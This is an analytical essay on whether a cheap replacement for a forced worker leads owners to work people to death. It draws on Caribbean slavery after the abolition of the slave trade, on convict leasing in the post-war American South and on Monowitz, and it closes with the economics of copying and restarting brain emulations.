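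The enslaved population of Minas Gerais, an inland region of Brazil, had natural increase in the nineteenth century, even though ships were still bringing Africans to Brazil for the first half of that century. The region had a varied economy that sold mostly to Brazilian buyers. The Bahamas, Anguilla and Barbuda also had natural increase in the last years of British slavery, and their enslaved people grew cotton, raked salt, raised livestock or worked at sea.

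Judging by these places, slavery and a supply of captives were probably not enough to cause natural decrease without a crop or industry that killed many of its workers. Sugar was the largest of these, but natural decrease also occurred on coffee plantations in the French islands and at many gold and silver mines.

The weakest part of Tadman's argument is the claim that deaths exceeded births among enslaved people on sugar plantations only when planters had access to a slave trade. This claim rests largely on Barbados. Jamaica's planters also lost their supply of Africans in 1808, but the island's enslaved population fell from about 347,000 in 1810 to 319,000 in 1830.

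## What happened when the supply of replacements was cut off?

Closing the slave trade raised the cost of replacing enslaved workers without changing the crop or the climate, so it is close to an experiment. If owners used people up because replacements were cheap, they should have taken better care of them once they could no longer buy replacements.

In a May 1789 speech to the House of Commons, reproduced in The Peel Web's *Debates on the slave trade*, William Wilberforce predicted that "humanity must be introduced" once a manager knew he could not buy more Africans to replace those whose deaths he had caused. He expected births to rise and the surplus of men to correct itself. But he also described a habit that might continue after a ban. When a planter's profits fell, he cut his slaves' food before his own comforts, because the immediate saving mattered more to him than the slaves' gradual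 destruction.

When replacing a worker who dies costs more, an owner has reason to work people less hard only if the value of extra work stays the same. If that value stayed the same after the slave trade was banned, death rates among people of the same age and sex should have fallen, and owners should have spent more on children. Total deaths are a poor test of this because the ban also changed the age makeup of the enslaved population.

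Planters had also begun to change their methods well before 1807. Philip Morgan's *Ending the Slave Trade* (2010) describes owners who hired outside gangs for the heaviest jobs and gave enslaved people more time to grow food on plots that roughly doubled in size between 1750 and 1810. In Barbados, an estate attorney said in 1801 that he would as soon advise throwing money into the sea as buying Africans. Yet by Morgan's account, planters were also working people harder than ever, because they put any labour they saved into other tasks. People could therefore be better fed and worked harder at the same time, and an improvement after 1807 could have continued an older trend.

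### The British colonies after 1807

Higman estimates that the enslaved population of the British Caribbean fell from 775,000 in 1807 to 665,000 in 1834, a drop of 14 percent, or a little under 0.6 percent a year. Some people gained their freedom or escaped, but deaths also exceeded births in most of the sugar colonies.

The losses were smaller than before the ban, as Stanley Engerman points out in a comment on Higman's chapter. From 1801 to 1808, Jamaica had a natural decrease of nearly 42,000, or almost 2 percent of the population a year. From 1810 to 1830, the island's enslaved population fell by about 0.4 percent a year.

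Part of this improvement came from the end of seasoning. If 15 to 20 percent of that period's 58,000 new arrivals died within three years, which is a fairly low estimate, these deaths accounted for 9,000 to 12,000 of the 42,000, and would explain about a third of the improvement. The growing share of women would have helped too, whatever owners did. Most British colonies had more enslaved women than men after 1815.

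The worst losses were in the newer sugar colonies, such as Trinidad and British Guiana, where planters had been buying many enslaved people until the ban. Between 1810 and 1830 the enslaved population of these colonies fell by 19 percent, compared with about 3 percent in the older sugar colonies other than Jamaica. As the people bought in the last years of the trade aged, the share of enslaved people over 50 in Demerara-Essequibo, part of British Guiana, rose from 4.3 percent in 1817 to 14.1 percent in 1832.

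### Separating Africans from Creoles

Among enslaved people in Jamaica, deaths exceeded births by a widening margin between 1817 and 1832. Some historians take this as a sign that owners were treating them worse because sugar prices were falling and emancipation seemed close. Ward (2023) argues in *Demographic trends in late‐slavery Jamaica, 1817–32* that these historians have mistaken the effects of ageing for those of harsher treatment.

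An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose 12 Africans and 15 Creoles die in a year, while African women have 10 babies and Creole women have 14, so deaths exceed births by 3. Ten years later, many of the Africans are old, so 16 of them die in a year and the women have only 3 babies. Creole deaths are still 15, but Creole women now have 18 babies. Total deaths exceed total births by 10, even though births to Creole women now exceed Creole deaths.

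Ward could separate the two groups because Britain had required its colonies to register enslaved people to curb smuggling. Jamaica's first register, in 1817, gave each person's name, sex, age and origin (African or Creole). Every three years until 1832, owners reported births, deaths, sales and escapes. In a blog post, Ward (2022) attributes most of the deficit to the ageing of the last Africans. By the late 1820s, Jamaica's Creoles were having enough children to maintain their numbers.

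Every child born in Jamaica counted as a Creole, even if the mother was African-born, so comparing Creole births with Creole deaths would make the Creole population seem to sustain itself earlier than it really did. This matters less by the late 1820s, when a woman who had landed at 20 in the last months of the legal trade was about 40 and nearing the end of her childbearing years.

Ward also found that babies and young children became considerably more likely to survive. We would expect this if the ban had raised the value of future workers, since a baby would do no useful work for years. He concludes that most owners were trying to preserve their workforce for the long term and did not expect emancipation to come when it did. People also ran away at a steady rate during the 1820s, which is some evidence that treatment did not generally get worse.

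This is the best evidence that planters responded to the ban as Wilberforce had predicted. But the registers begin ten years after the ban, so they can't show whether children's chances of survival started to improve in 1807 or much earlier. From 1823 the British government was also pressing the colonies to adopt amelioration. Little direct evidence survives about workloads, so owners may have taken more care of babies while making adults work as hard as before.

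Enslaved women in the British Caribbean also seem to have become more likely to have children. By Kenneth Morgan's figures, the share who were childless had fallen from about half to perhaps a third by emancipation, still far above the level in the United States.

### Heights

*The amelioration of British West Indian slavery* (Ward, 2018) uses the reported heights of runaways and former slaves held in Jamaican workhouses between 1788 and 1838 to examine the older view that planters substantially improved conditions from the late eighteenth century.

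Philip Morgan reports that Creoles were on average three to four centimetres taller than Africans in the British islands. This suggests that Creoles had better diets or less illness in childhood than the captives had in Africa. The height difference doesn't measure the effect of the ban, though. A 25-year-old Creole whom a workhouse clerk measured in 1815 was born in about 1790 and finished growing before or soon after the trade ended. Only people measured from the late 1820s onward could have spent their whole childhoods under the ban.

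Like the American height records, these may over-represent strong people, who were perhaps more likely to run away. This would distort a comparison over time only if the kind of person who ran away changed.

### Women in the fields at Mesopotamia

Joseph Foster Barham the younger stopped buying Africans for Mesopotamia, his Jamaican estate, in 1792, fifteen years before Britain abolished the slave trade. According to Brasenose College's *Did abolition of the transatlantic slave trade damage enslaved women's health?*, he was appalled by the trade and voted with Wilberforce as a member of Parliament. However, he kept buying people from other Jamaican estates as replacements until 1820.

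After he withdrew from the trade, the estate sent more women to work in the cane fields. In *Surviving slavery*, Forster and Smith (2011) examined what happened to these women, using records of 1,099 people who lived on the estate between 1762 and 1832. They used survival analysis, which compares the risk of death at each point among those still living. This method counts a woman who was alive when the records ended as having survived until then, even though her date of death is unknown.

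Forster and Smith found that women who first appear in the records under the younger Barham were more likely to die than women who first appear under his father. According to the Brasenose summary, which divides the two groups at 1792, the risk was 55 to 75 percent higher. If 4 in 100 of the earlier women died each year, for example, about 6 or 7 in 100 of the later women would have. Forster and Smith found no such difference for men.

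They also estimated how much field work shortened lives. Simply comparing field workers with other workers would understate the harm, because managers moved people to lighter work as their health failed. Many people whose health field work had ruined would therefore die while listed as watchmen or nurses, and their deaths would count against those jobs instead of field work.

To deal with this, Forster and Smith used a method called g-estimation. It starts with a guess about the effect of field work, such as that each year in the gang uses up as much life as 1.4 years elsewhere. The researcher uses the guess to calculate how long each person would have lived without field work. If the guess is right, then among people with the same recorded age, health and work history, the average of these lifespans should be the same for those whom managers sent to the field and those they did not. The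 researcher tries different guesses until the averages match.

Continuous field work shortened survival by an estimated 30 percent compared with never doing field work. A woman who would have lived another 20 years without it would have lived about 14 with it. In an earlier working paper, Forster and Smith (2009) put the reduction at 20 to 40 percent.

The method depends on the records containing everything managers considered when they assigned work. If managers chose women who looked strong for field work, and bookkeepers did not record this, field work was probably even more harmful than the estimate suggests.

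It's less clear that field work caused the whole 55 percent increase in women's deaths. If the yearly risk of death were the same at every age, shortening life by 30 percent would mean raising that risk by about 43 percent. Even that assumes that all the later women worked continuously in the field and none of the earlier women did, when many of the earlier women had. The calculation is rough because the risk of death rises with age, but something else probably contributed. For example, some of the women Barham bought from other estates may have arrived worn out. Forster and Smith offer the change in work only as a possible explanation.

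Women were especially exposed to this change because few of them could move into skilled trades. In the sugar colonies Higman studied, the share of men working in the fields peaked at about 65 percent at age 20, while the share of women passed 80 percent by about age 30. When ships stopped bringing more men than women, women came to outnumber men in the field gangs of Jamaica and the older sugar colonies.

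### Ten years' notice in St Croix

Denmark gave its planters much longer to prepare. In March 1792 it announced a ban on the slave trade that took effect in 1803. Ernst Schimmelmann, the finance minister behind the decision, was also the largest slave owner in the Danish West Indies. According to Philip Morgan, Schimmelmann claimed that births on his own estates nearly made up for deaths.

The government wanted other estates to reach the same position, so it exempted imported women from the usual taxes to encourage planters to buy more of them before the ban (Hall, *Maritime Maroons*). But it also wanted planters to buy extra enslaved workers while they still could. *Imperial Reform and the 1792 Abolition of the Danish Slave Trade* (Einarsson, 2026) says that Denmark opened the trade, previously a monopoly, to all its nationals and even subsidised it.

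*The Paradox of Abolition* (2024), by Justin Roberts, Philip Morgan and Rasmus Christensen, examined the results on St Croix, the main Danish sugar island. In the Same Sea, the research project where Christensen worked, described the findings in an announcement, *New Publication* (2024). Planters bought Africans on a massive scale and made people work harder. They also partly switched to Otaheite cane, which required more work but could grow on poorer land, so they planted more land with sugar. Mortality rose in both the short and long term.

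Buying early made financial sense because planters knew that replacements would soon be much harder to get. They also worked enslaved people harder, although the same reasoning favored taking better care of those they already held, who would be worth more after 1803. The ban may not have been the only cause, since the revolt in Saint-Domingue raised sugar prices at the same time and gave planters everywhere a reason to expand.

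Some of the extra deaths in the 1790s would have happened even without harder work, because so many new arrivals were going through seasoning. But seasoning can't explain higher mortality long after imports stopped. The larger area under cane is a better explanation, since planters had expanded using thousands of new arrivals and later had to work that land without them.

St Croix's enslaved population fell from 25,452 in 1797 to 24,330 in 1815, 19,876 in 1835 and 16,706 in 1846, according to Hall. Some people gained their freedom, but Hall attributes the decline to deaths exceeding births. By 1815 women slightly outnumbered men, so a shortage of women cannot have been the reason.

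According to *Sources on slavery in the Danish West Indies*, a guide from Rigsarkivet, the Danish national archives, many planters still believed after the transition that they could not maintain the enslaved population without imports. Between 1803 and 1848, the colonial government tried to extend and improve the midwife service so that more babies would survive, as Jensen describes in *To the Advantage of the Plantation Owners*. The end of imports made children a greater concern on St Croix, as it did in Jamaica, but St Croix's enslaved population kept falling.

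### A sugar estate with more births than deaths

Grand Sable, on the British island of St Vincent, was one of the few Caribbean sugar estates where the enslaved population grew through births. Its owner, the Reverend Thomas Browne, described the estate in September 1832, less than a year before Parliament voted to abolish slavery. Defenders of slavery seized on Grand Sable as proof that humane owners could solve the problem gradually, without emancipation or more interference from London.

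Smith (2018), in *‘Not that of mere accident, but of humane treatment’*, finds their explanations inadequate and argues that other ones fit the surviving evidence better. Browne had an interest in crediting his own kindness. His allies chose Grand Sable because it was exceptional, and a few estates would probably have had more births than deaths however their owners behaved.

Suppose an estate averages 5 births and 6 deaths a year. If both vary randomly from year to year, births will still exceed deaths in about one decade out of six. That would be more likely on an estate with many young Creole women and few elderly Africans. To show that good treatment made the difference, we would need to compare Grand Sable with estates that held similar people but treated them worse.

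Abolitionists had also used exceptional estates as evidence. In 1791 Wilberforce cited Philip Gibbes of Barbados, who said he would blame his manager if the number of people on his estate fell. Wilberforce argued from such estates that planters could manage without the slave trade. Forty years later, defenders of slavery used Grand Sable to argue that planters could be trusted to reform slavery themselves.

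### Fewer workers on the same land

A planter who lost workers after the ban still had the same fields and mill, so each remaining worker's effort became more valuable. Smith found that on 108 sugar estates in St Vincent between 1817 and 1827, having 1 percent more enslaved workers raised output by about 0.15 to 0.25 percent. If the figure is 0.2, an estate that lost a fifth of its workers would lose only about 4 percent of its crop, and output per remaining worker would rise by about 20 percent. An extra hour from those who remained would also be worth about 20 percent more, if it could make up for an hour from someone who had died.

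The figure may partly reflect overwork, though. If planters who lost workers drove the rest harder, their crops would have fallen less.

A shortage can therefore lead an owner to work people harder even when a death costs him more. In the earlier invented example, the harsher regime was more profitable only if a replacement cost less than 80, so at a cost of 100 the owner chose the milder one. Now suppose a ban raises the replacement cost to 110, while the shortage raises the harsher regime's extra output per worker from 4 to 6. The harsher regime is then more profitable at any replacement cost below 120, so the owner switches to it.

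This happens only if the value of extra work rises faster than the price of a worker. A shortage that owners expect to last should raise the value of all a worker's future work, so the price of a worker should rise at least as fast. But an indebted planter, or an agent paid by this year's crop, gives much less weight to future work. A shortage is therefore most dangerous to workers when the person in charge is thinking only a few years ahead. If Ward is right that most Jamaican owners planned for the long term, this could help explain why he found no general deterioration there.

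Planters also responded to the shortage by moving people from other work into sugar. The economist Gerald Friedman, in another comment on Higman's chapter, points out that this shift was largest in the newer sugar colonies, where the enslaved population fell most. The numbers below for those colonies follow from Higman's estimates.

| Main work | 1810 | 1830 |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar | 134,800 | 140,500 |
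| Coffee | 35,000 | 15,900 |
| Cotton | 33,000 | 8,000 |
| Everything else | 43,600 | 34,900 |
| Total | 246,400 | 199,300 |

These colonies had about 47,000 fewer enslaved people in 1830 than in 1810, but nearly 6,000 more in sugar. Some planters probably left cotton because its price was falling. The shift to sugar put a larger share of enslaved people into the deadliest of the main crops, so the overall death rate could rise even if no sugar planter treated his workers any worse.

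British restrictions on moving enslaved people between colonies also kept some owners from feeling the full effect of the shortage. Under these restrictions, owners in the older islands could not freely sell people to Trinidad or British Guiana, where prices were higher, whereas Virginia owners could sell people to Mississippi. A death therefore cost the island owners less than it would have in an open market.

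The ban could also improve or worsen the treatment of mothers and babies. It made a baby more valuable as a future worker, so an owner had more reason to pay for a midwife. But it also made the mother's immediate work in the cane field more valuable, so he had more reason to send her back to it.

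## What happened when employers paid almost nothing for a worker's death?

Even in the 1680s, when slave prices were low, a planter in the Americas paid about £20 for each African he bought, and he lost that money if the person died. After the American Civil War, Southern states rented prisoners to companies, which paid no purchase price and lost very little when a prisoner died. These companies were in much the same position as someone who could copy an emulation for free.

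The standard history of this system, known as convict leasing, is Mancini's *One Dies, Get Another* (1996). Its title is a remark comparing convicts with slaves, usually attributed to a Southern employer in 1883. It isn't clear who first recorded it, so it is weak evidence of what employers thought. But Adamson (1983), in *Punishment After Slavery*, quotes others who made the same point. South Carolina's prison warden admitted in 1880 that there would have been far fewer casualties if convicts had been "property having a value to preserve". A machinist in North Carolina said that a convict worked in the worst places "because if he dies it is a small loss".

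### The terms of a lease

The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865 except as a punishment for crime. The war had damaged almost every Southern prison, and state governments had little money for repairs, so they leased prisoners to railroads, mines and plantations. Usually the company housed, fed, guarded and punished the prisoners and kept whatever they produced. State officials often had little idea what happened to them. In 1874 the president of Louisiana's prison board said that for all he knew the convicts were at the bottom of the Mississippi.

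States leased convicts to employers at low rents. Georgia's first lease, in May 1868, gave a railroad 100 prisoners for a year for $2,500, or $25 each, according to the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *The New South and the New Slavery*. In 1883, Tennessee sought at least $100,000 a year for its prison and about 1,300 convicts, or roughly $75 each. Arkansas and Mississippi at first paid contractors to take prisoners. By contrast, buying an enslaved young male field hand in New Orleans cost about $1,500 in 1860.

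A higher rent would not necessarily have protected prisoners. A company that paid a yearly rent for each prisoner could stop paying when he died, so the rent was part of his upkeep, not his replacement cost. Raising it would have reduced the company's profit without making a death more expensive. Under a lump-sum lease like Tennessee's, however, the company went on paying the same rent after a prisoner died and lost his labour until the courts sent someone else. Even then, it could lose at most the work he would have done in the rest of his sentence.

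Courts could supply many convict workers. Mississippi's "pig law" made stealing property worth more than $10, including pigs, punishable by up to five years of hard labour. The state had 272 convicts in 1874 and 1,072 by the end of 1877.

South Carolina charged companies for prisoners who escaped, and by late 1881 the companies owed the state about $25,000 in penalties. A guard who shot a fleeing prisoner could therefore save his employer money.

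### Death rates

The novelist George Washington Cable collected death rates from official reports for an 1883 essay, which he reprinted in *The Silent South*. The table gives his figures and two from Adamson, for the Milner mine and the Greenwood and Augusta Railroad.

| State and period | Where the prisoners worked | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia, 1880–81 | Inside the state prison | 1.5% |
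| Virginia, 1880–81 | Richmond and Alleghany Railroad | 11% |
| North Carolina, 1879–80 | Railroads | 11.5% |
| Texas, 1879–80 | Railroads | 4.7% |
| Texas, 1879–80 | Plantations | 4.9% |
| Texas, 1879–80 | Ironworks | 5.4% |
| Texas, 1879–80 | Woodcutting camps | Over 25% |
| Mississippi, 1880–81 | Gangs outside the prison | Over 8% |
| Louisiana, 1881 | Prison and camps together | 14% |
| Alabama, 1883 | Milner coal mine | 36% |
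| South Carolina, late 1870s | Greenwood and Augusta Railroad | 53% |

Cable put the usual death rate in well-managed American prisons at roughly 1.6 percent a year, about a third of the rate on the Texas railroads. In a review of Mancini's book, Brinkley (1999) reports that leased convicts in Alabama died at about ten times the rate of prisoners in states without leasing.

Before the war, about 1.5 percent of enslaved people past infancy, including older children and the elderly, died each year. North Carolina's railroad convicts died at seven or eight times that rate.

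Cable probably exaggerated when he wrote that prisoners rarely survived ten years. At North Carolina's death rate, nearly three in ten would have survived that long. He pointed out that no long-sentence prisoner on Mississippi's roll in 1881 had served eleven years, but the state had few convicts in 1870, and some of them had since escaped or received pardons.

### Were free replacements the cause?

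Virginia offers the most useful comparison because the state prison and the railroad both held Virginia convicts in the same year. Those on the railroad died about seven times as often. About a quarter of the railroad deaths were accidents that Cable thought came with the work. Excluding those accidents, the railroad's death rate was still a little over 8 percent.

The companies probably didn't receive sicker men. North Carolina leased out only able-bodied prisoners, and Tennessee's warden said he did the same. Both states also took back men who became too ill to work, which made the camps look safer than they were. Cable corrected for this in North Carolina by adding to the railroad deaths 21 men who had died in prison after returning. In Texas, however, companies put men with incurable diseases to the hardest labour.

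The kind of work affected how often prisoners died. In Texas, companies paid nothing for a death at any site, but prisoners in the woodcutting camps died at least five times as often as those on plantations. Free replacements can't explain that difference, just as slave prices couldn't explain why sugar was deadlier than other crops.

Being able to replace workers for free also did little harm in the better Northern prisons. Manufacturers there hired convicts under the contract system, and they too had paid nothing to acquire them. But the convicts worked inside the prison for set hours, and state officials controlled their discipline and care. Under leasing, the company that profited from the work controlled where and how long convicts worked, as well as their discipline and care.

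State control did not always protect prisoners, though. In 1880 as many people died inside North Carolina's own prison as in New York's Auburn and Sing Sing together, which held eight times as many prisoners. That count leaves out the men whose health had been ruined by railroad work. The prison's directors wanted to finish a permanent building, but the legislature was trying to save money, and a prisoner's death cost it nothing either. The state would not pay for the building, so prisoners spent the winter in unheated wooden ones.

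Adamson thinks the brutality of the camps went far beyond what was needed to keep prisoners working. He sees leasing partly as a way to restore white supremacy. In Georgia in 1878, 1,122 of the 1,239 convicts were black, and Mississippi sent black prisoners out to plantations and railroads while keeping white ones inside. His argument fits the evidence of starvation and torture, because even an employer who could replace workers for free would lose output if he left them too weak to work. So some of the deaths probably resulted from racial hatred, or from overseers who didn't care, rather than from a calculation about profit.

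Lessees did take some losses into account. Tennessee's warden reported that they demanded punishments that would not keep a man from working. Locking him in a cell for a week meant losing a week of his labour, but lessees had much less reason to avoid working him in a way that might kill him the next year.

Mancini argues that higher rents and years of economic decline ended convict leasing, and that moral opposition played only a minor part. In Georgia, according to Brinkley, companies eventually had to bid as much for convicts as they would have paid free workers. States then put prisoners to work for the public, often in chain gangs. The states also paid nothing when a prisoner died, and Brinkley thinks prisoners' lives remained short and brutal.

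### The Greenwood and Augusta Railroad

The directors of the railroad with the highest death rate in the table defended themselves in a letter that the *Newberry Herald* printed in December 1879. They admitted that about half of their convicts had died in a little over two years, and that about half of those deaths occurred in the five months after 20 April 1879. Adamson's figure of 53 percent a year may refer to those five months.

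The directors blamed scurvy and the poor health of new arrivals. In April the prison had sent them 75 convicts, whom they accepted without a medical examination. Their contract promised able-bodied workers, but seven of these convicts were under fifteen, and others had syphilis or epilepsy. The directors also wrote that more convicts had died in the state prison the year before than on their railroad. They didn't give the number of prisoners in each place, so we can't compare the death rates.

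The directors' own account suggests that many of the new arrivals were not already dying when they came, though some may well have been. After doctors identified scurvy in August, the company began supplying fresh meat, fruit and vegetables, and the convicts' health improved almost at once. Only one person at the stockade died of disease in the month before the letter. Better food could have prevented the earlier deaths, although the directors said that a drought had made vegetables hard to get.

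The directors insisted that they had a financial interest in treating the convicts well, because they needed them to finish the railroad. This was partly true, since a death would delay the work if the courts and the prison could not send enough people. Replacements were cheap, but the supply was limited enough that in April the directors had gladly taken everyone offered.

Even so, a company that lost $1,500 with each death would probably have taken less than four months to find out why its workers were dying. The state was slow too. In April the prison's board had ordered its superintendent and surgeon to visit every camp, but according to the directors, neither came to theirs until late August. Low replacement cost helps explain why nobody with the power to stop the scurvy acted sooner, though it may not have caused the disease.

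### Irish labourers in place of enslaved workers

Adamson reports that before 1865, mining and tunnelling contractors who hired enslaved workers had to compensate the owner if a worker died in an accident, so they took some trouble over safety. They had no such reason to protect convicts.

Some owners also insured the lives of people they hired out. A policy that paid a person's full value would have removed the owner's financial reason to keep him from dangerous work. If the insurer charged more for dangerous jobs or covered only part of the person's value, the owner would still have had some reason to be careful.

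Employers could also avoid losing enslaved workers by giving dangerous jobs to other people. Financial History (2021) recounts that Frederick Law Olmsted, travelling through the South in the 1850s, asked a steamboat worker why black labourers had safer tasks than Irish ones. The man replied that the black workers were "worth too much to be risked here". If an Irishman fell overboard or broke his back, he said, "nobody loses anything". He was counting only losses to owners, not those to the Irishman and his family.

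This comparison avoids some of the problems with comparing Jamaica and Virginia, because both groups worked for the same employer on the same boat. But it rests on one man's explanation, with no record of how many workers in either group died. Prejudice against the Irish may also have influenced who got which job. A free worker could in principle refuse a dangerous job or ask for more money, which would make the danger costly to his employer. But a poor immigrant was not in a strong position to do either.

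Owners did not generally keep enslaved people out of dangerous work. Enslaved men served as deck hands on Alabama's rivers, according to the Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Steamboats in Alabama*, and one traveller reported that black boatmen rarely got an undisturbed night's sleep. Enslaved people also worked in mines and lumber camps, on railroads and on malarial farmland.

Olmsted's story therefore supports only the narrow claim that an employer with both kinds of worker available sometimes gave the riskiest task to the one whose death would cost him less. Nobody seems to have counted how often this happened, and the number of enslaved people in hazardous jobs suggests it was far from a general rule.

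### Prisoners rented to I.G. Farben

The economist Bryan Caplan cites twentieth-century forced labour when he discusses how owners would treat emulations. One of the worst examples is Monowitz, a concentration camp at Auschwitz whose prisoners built a synthetic rubber and fuel plant for the German chemical company I.G. Farben.

The company rented these prisoners by the day from the SS, the Nazi organisation that ran the camps. From October 1942, firms at Auschwitz paid four Reichsmarks a day for a skilled man and three for an unskilled one, according to a passage by the historian Nikolaus Wachsmann on Babelio. In Germany itself the rates were six and four. The prisoners received none of this. At Dachau, the money left after their upkeep went to the German state, as the Haus der Bayerischen Geschichte explains.

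A daily fee gives an employer a reason to get rid of weak workers. I.G. Farben paid the same for an unskilled man who had just arrived as for one who could barely stand, so it gained by replacing the weaker man. Prisoners who became sick, injured or emaciated were sent to Birkenau, the nearby extermination camp, to be killed, and stronger new arrivals took their places. This account comes from BASF's *Forced Labor at the I.G. Farben Factory in Auschwitz*, a history by one of the companies that formed I.G. Farben. A former prisoner quoted by Alpha History said these selections took place every three to six weeks, in addition to those in the camp hospital.

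BASF estimates that about 41,000 people passed through Monowitz and its subcamps, and that about 30,000 of them were killed. The Auschwitz-Birkenau State Museum estimates that about 10,000 died as a result of working for I.G. Farben. Monowitz operated for about 27 months and held about 11,000 prisoners at its peak. If most of the 10,000 died there, even this lower figure implies that at least 40 percent of the prisoners died each year on average, and probably far more, because the camp usually held fewer prisoners. The International Business Times gives a life expectancy of three to four months at the plant and one month in the outlying mines.

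The company did spend a little to keep prisoners able to work. The museum notes that the barracks at Monowitz had windows and winter heating, unlike many others at Auschwitz, and that prisoners got an extra portion of watery soup. Even though replacing a prisoner cost the company nothing, extra food could raise the day's output by more than the food cost.

The SS had a purpose beyond supplying companies with labour. Most of the prisoners at Monowitz were Jews, whom the Nazi government intended to murder, and the Jewish Virtual Library's *Auschwitz-Birkenau* describes work at Auschwitz as one of the means of destroying prisoners. A low replacement cost cannot explain why the SS sent people too weak to work to gas chambers instead of hospitals. But I.G. Farben had no financial reason to object, because the SS kept sending new prisoners at the same daily rate.

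## How does near-free copying change the owner's calculation?

A company that leased convicts lost almost nothing when one died, but it had to wait for the courts to send another. An owner of emulations could replace one immediately by making a copy. If his replacement cost, P, were zero, he would have no financial reason to avoid a pace of work that killed them.

But P would not be exactly zero, because the price of an enslaved worker covered several things that an owner of emulations would pay for separately. A planter who bought a field hand got a living person, the upbringing someone else had provided, and whatever that person had learned, and he lost all of these when the person died.

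### Four costs instead of one price

| Cost | When the owner pays | Closest plantation equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning a person and training the emulation | Once | Rearing and training a worker |
| Making a copy | Each time he starts one | None |
| Running a copy | Every hour it runs | Food, clothing and housing |
| Losing what a copy has learned since its last saved state | When a copy ends or breaks down | Losing a dead worker's skills |

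Only the cost of making a copy is close to zero. At recent prices, mapping a brain for the first scan would cost trillions of dollars. In *The Age of Em*, a book about an economy of emulations, Hanson (2016) expects the first scans to destroy the brains of people at the peak of their careers. But a high scanning cost would not protect the copies. Suppose scanning and training cost $1 billion and the owner runs a million copies. Each copy has to earn $1,000 to recover this, but if one breaks down, the owner loses none of the $1 billion because he still has the saved state.

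An employer who rents emulations could face a higher replacement cost. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) compares trained emulations to software, which companies sell for much more than it costs to copy because they have to recover development costs. If the seller charged for every copy started, the employer would pay that fee again each time he replaced a copy he had used up. If he instead paid for the right to run one copy at a time, he could restart it as often as he liked at no extra charge.

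Making a copy takes some time as well as money. In 1994 Hanson assumed, as an example, that an emulation would need 10¹⁵ bits of fast memory, or 125 terabytes. A link carrying one terabyte a second would load that in about two minutes. This delay hardly matters for a copy that thinks at human speed. But Hanson thinks a typical emulation would run about 1,000 times faster, so it could do 35 hours of work in that time. The owner would need a much faster link, or spare hardware on which to load the next copy in advance. Hanson evidently expects such problems to be solvable, because he thinks it would be practical for emulations to save an archive copy at least every five minutes of their own time.

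Running costs are harder to avoid. Hanson estimates that an emulation's running cost is roughly proportional to its speed, so an hour of its own experience costs about the same whether it runs fast or slowly. (All hours below are in the copy's own time.) He also expects competition between emulations to push wages down to at most about four times the cost of hardware and utilities. An owner in that position would care a great deal about how much work he got from each hour.

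### When to replace a tired copy

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes how an owner could avoid paying to run tired workers. The owner would save an emulation's state regularly and find the moment when it worked best. For each short task, he would start a copy from that state, delete it when it finished, and give the hardware to another fresh copy. Shulman thinks this might raise productivity severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour, since people's output varies a lot with tiredness and boredom and they do no work while asleep.

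The best time to restart depends on how fast a copy tires and how much a restart costs. The following figures are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose a rested copy produces 1 unit an hour, and after t hours of work its output has fallen to 1 − 0.05t. Each restart costs the owner k hours of rested output. If he runs every copy for T hours, his average output per hour, after paying for the restart, is

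1 − 0.025T − k/T

A longer shift spreads the cost of the restart over more hours, but the extra hours are tired ones. The average is highest when

T = √(2k/0.05)

| Cost of a restart (k) | Best shift | Average output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 hours of output | 8 hours | 0.60 |
| 0.1 hours (6 minutes) | 2 hours | 0.90 |
| 0.001 hours (3.6 seconds) | 12 minutes | 0.99 |

The owner does best to start again once a copy's output has fallen to the average for its whole shift. As restarts get cheaper, he ends copies sooner, so they tire less.

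An emulation that kept its memories and slept would produce less per hour of running time. Hanson thinks such a worker might work 12 hours a day. If it tired at the same rate, it would produce 8.4 units in that time, but the owner would also pay to run it for the other 12 hours. Its average would be 0.35 units an hour, so a series of 12-minute copies would produce nearly three times as much on the same hardware. Running the emulation slowly while it slept would not help, because each subjective hour of sleep would still cost about the same.

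Hanson calls copies made for a short task "spurs", and estimates that using them would cut costs by a factor of two or three. The illustration gives a similar figure, but it uses an invented rate of fatigue. The saving from not running workers while they rest doesn't depend on that rate. If a worker rested half the time, that saving alone would double output per hour of running.

### Work that depends on memory

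A fresh copy also lacks whatever the previous copy learned. If it must spend 96 minutes reading a legal file before it can take over, that time becomes part of k, and the best shift rises from 12 minutes back to 8 hours. If catching up takes 3.6 hours, the best shift is 12 hours. Once it takes more than about 4.2 hours, restarting produces less on average than the 0.35 units an hour the owner gets by letting the same copy sleep. The owner would then keep the copy and let it rest, as employers of human workers have to.

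Shulman suggests a way to avoid part of this cost. The owner could let one copy learn what the job requires, save its state, and use that state for many short tasks. The saved state would preserve the copy's tiredness along with its knowledge, so he would want to let the copy rest before saving it. The copy would need to rest only once. If he then started 1,000 copies from the saved state, 12 hours of rest would work out to about 43 seconds of running time per copy.

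This works well when many copies need the same knowledge, such as product details that customers keep asking about, but it doesn't work when each hour's work depends on the hour before, as it might in a long negotiation. Hanson expects short-lived copies to do most of the work, with many of their tasks taking about an hour, but he notes that an owner who uses them gives up the chance for workers to learn from those tasks.

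### Rested copies, unpunished harm

On these assumptions, emulations should be much less exhausted than people on a sugar plantation. During the Louisiana boiling season, people worked eighteen-hour days. If they had tired at the rate in the illustration, they would have produced only about an eighth as much in the last hour as in the first. A planter with cane about to spoil might still want that last hour of work, because he couldn't create a rested crew to take over. An owner of emulations could, so he would lose money by keeping exhausted copies at work.

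But the owner would also have no financial reason to avoid harm that did not reduce output before the next restart. Suppose that terrifying a copy makes it work 2 percent faster for an hour but leaves it too distressed to work for the next month. A planter would have had no financial reason to do this to an enslaved worker, because a month's work is worth far more than 2 percent of an hour's. An owner who ended the copy after that hour would gain the extra output without losing a month's work, because the next copy would start from a state saved before the harm.

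Shulman describes how an owner could alter copies' software to imitate drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes, looking for alterations that made them more productive. He expects most such experiments to leave the copies cognitively impaired or mentally ill. If an owner tried 1,000 alterations, each on a different copy, 999 might do damage and one might raise output by 1 percent. Running a million copies of the improved version would then add as much output as 10,000 extra workers. The owner could delete the damaged copies and reuse their hardware, whereas a planter who injured 999 people to find a 1 percent improvement would have ruined himself.

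Outsiders might also find it hard to tell what had happened. Hanson pointed out in 1994 that someone could torture an emulation without leaving any physical evidence. An owner who then deleted the copy would destroy the main witness.

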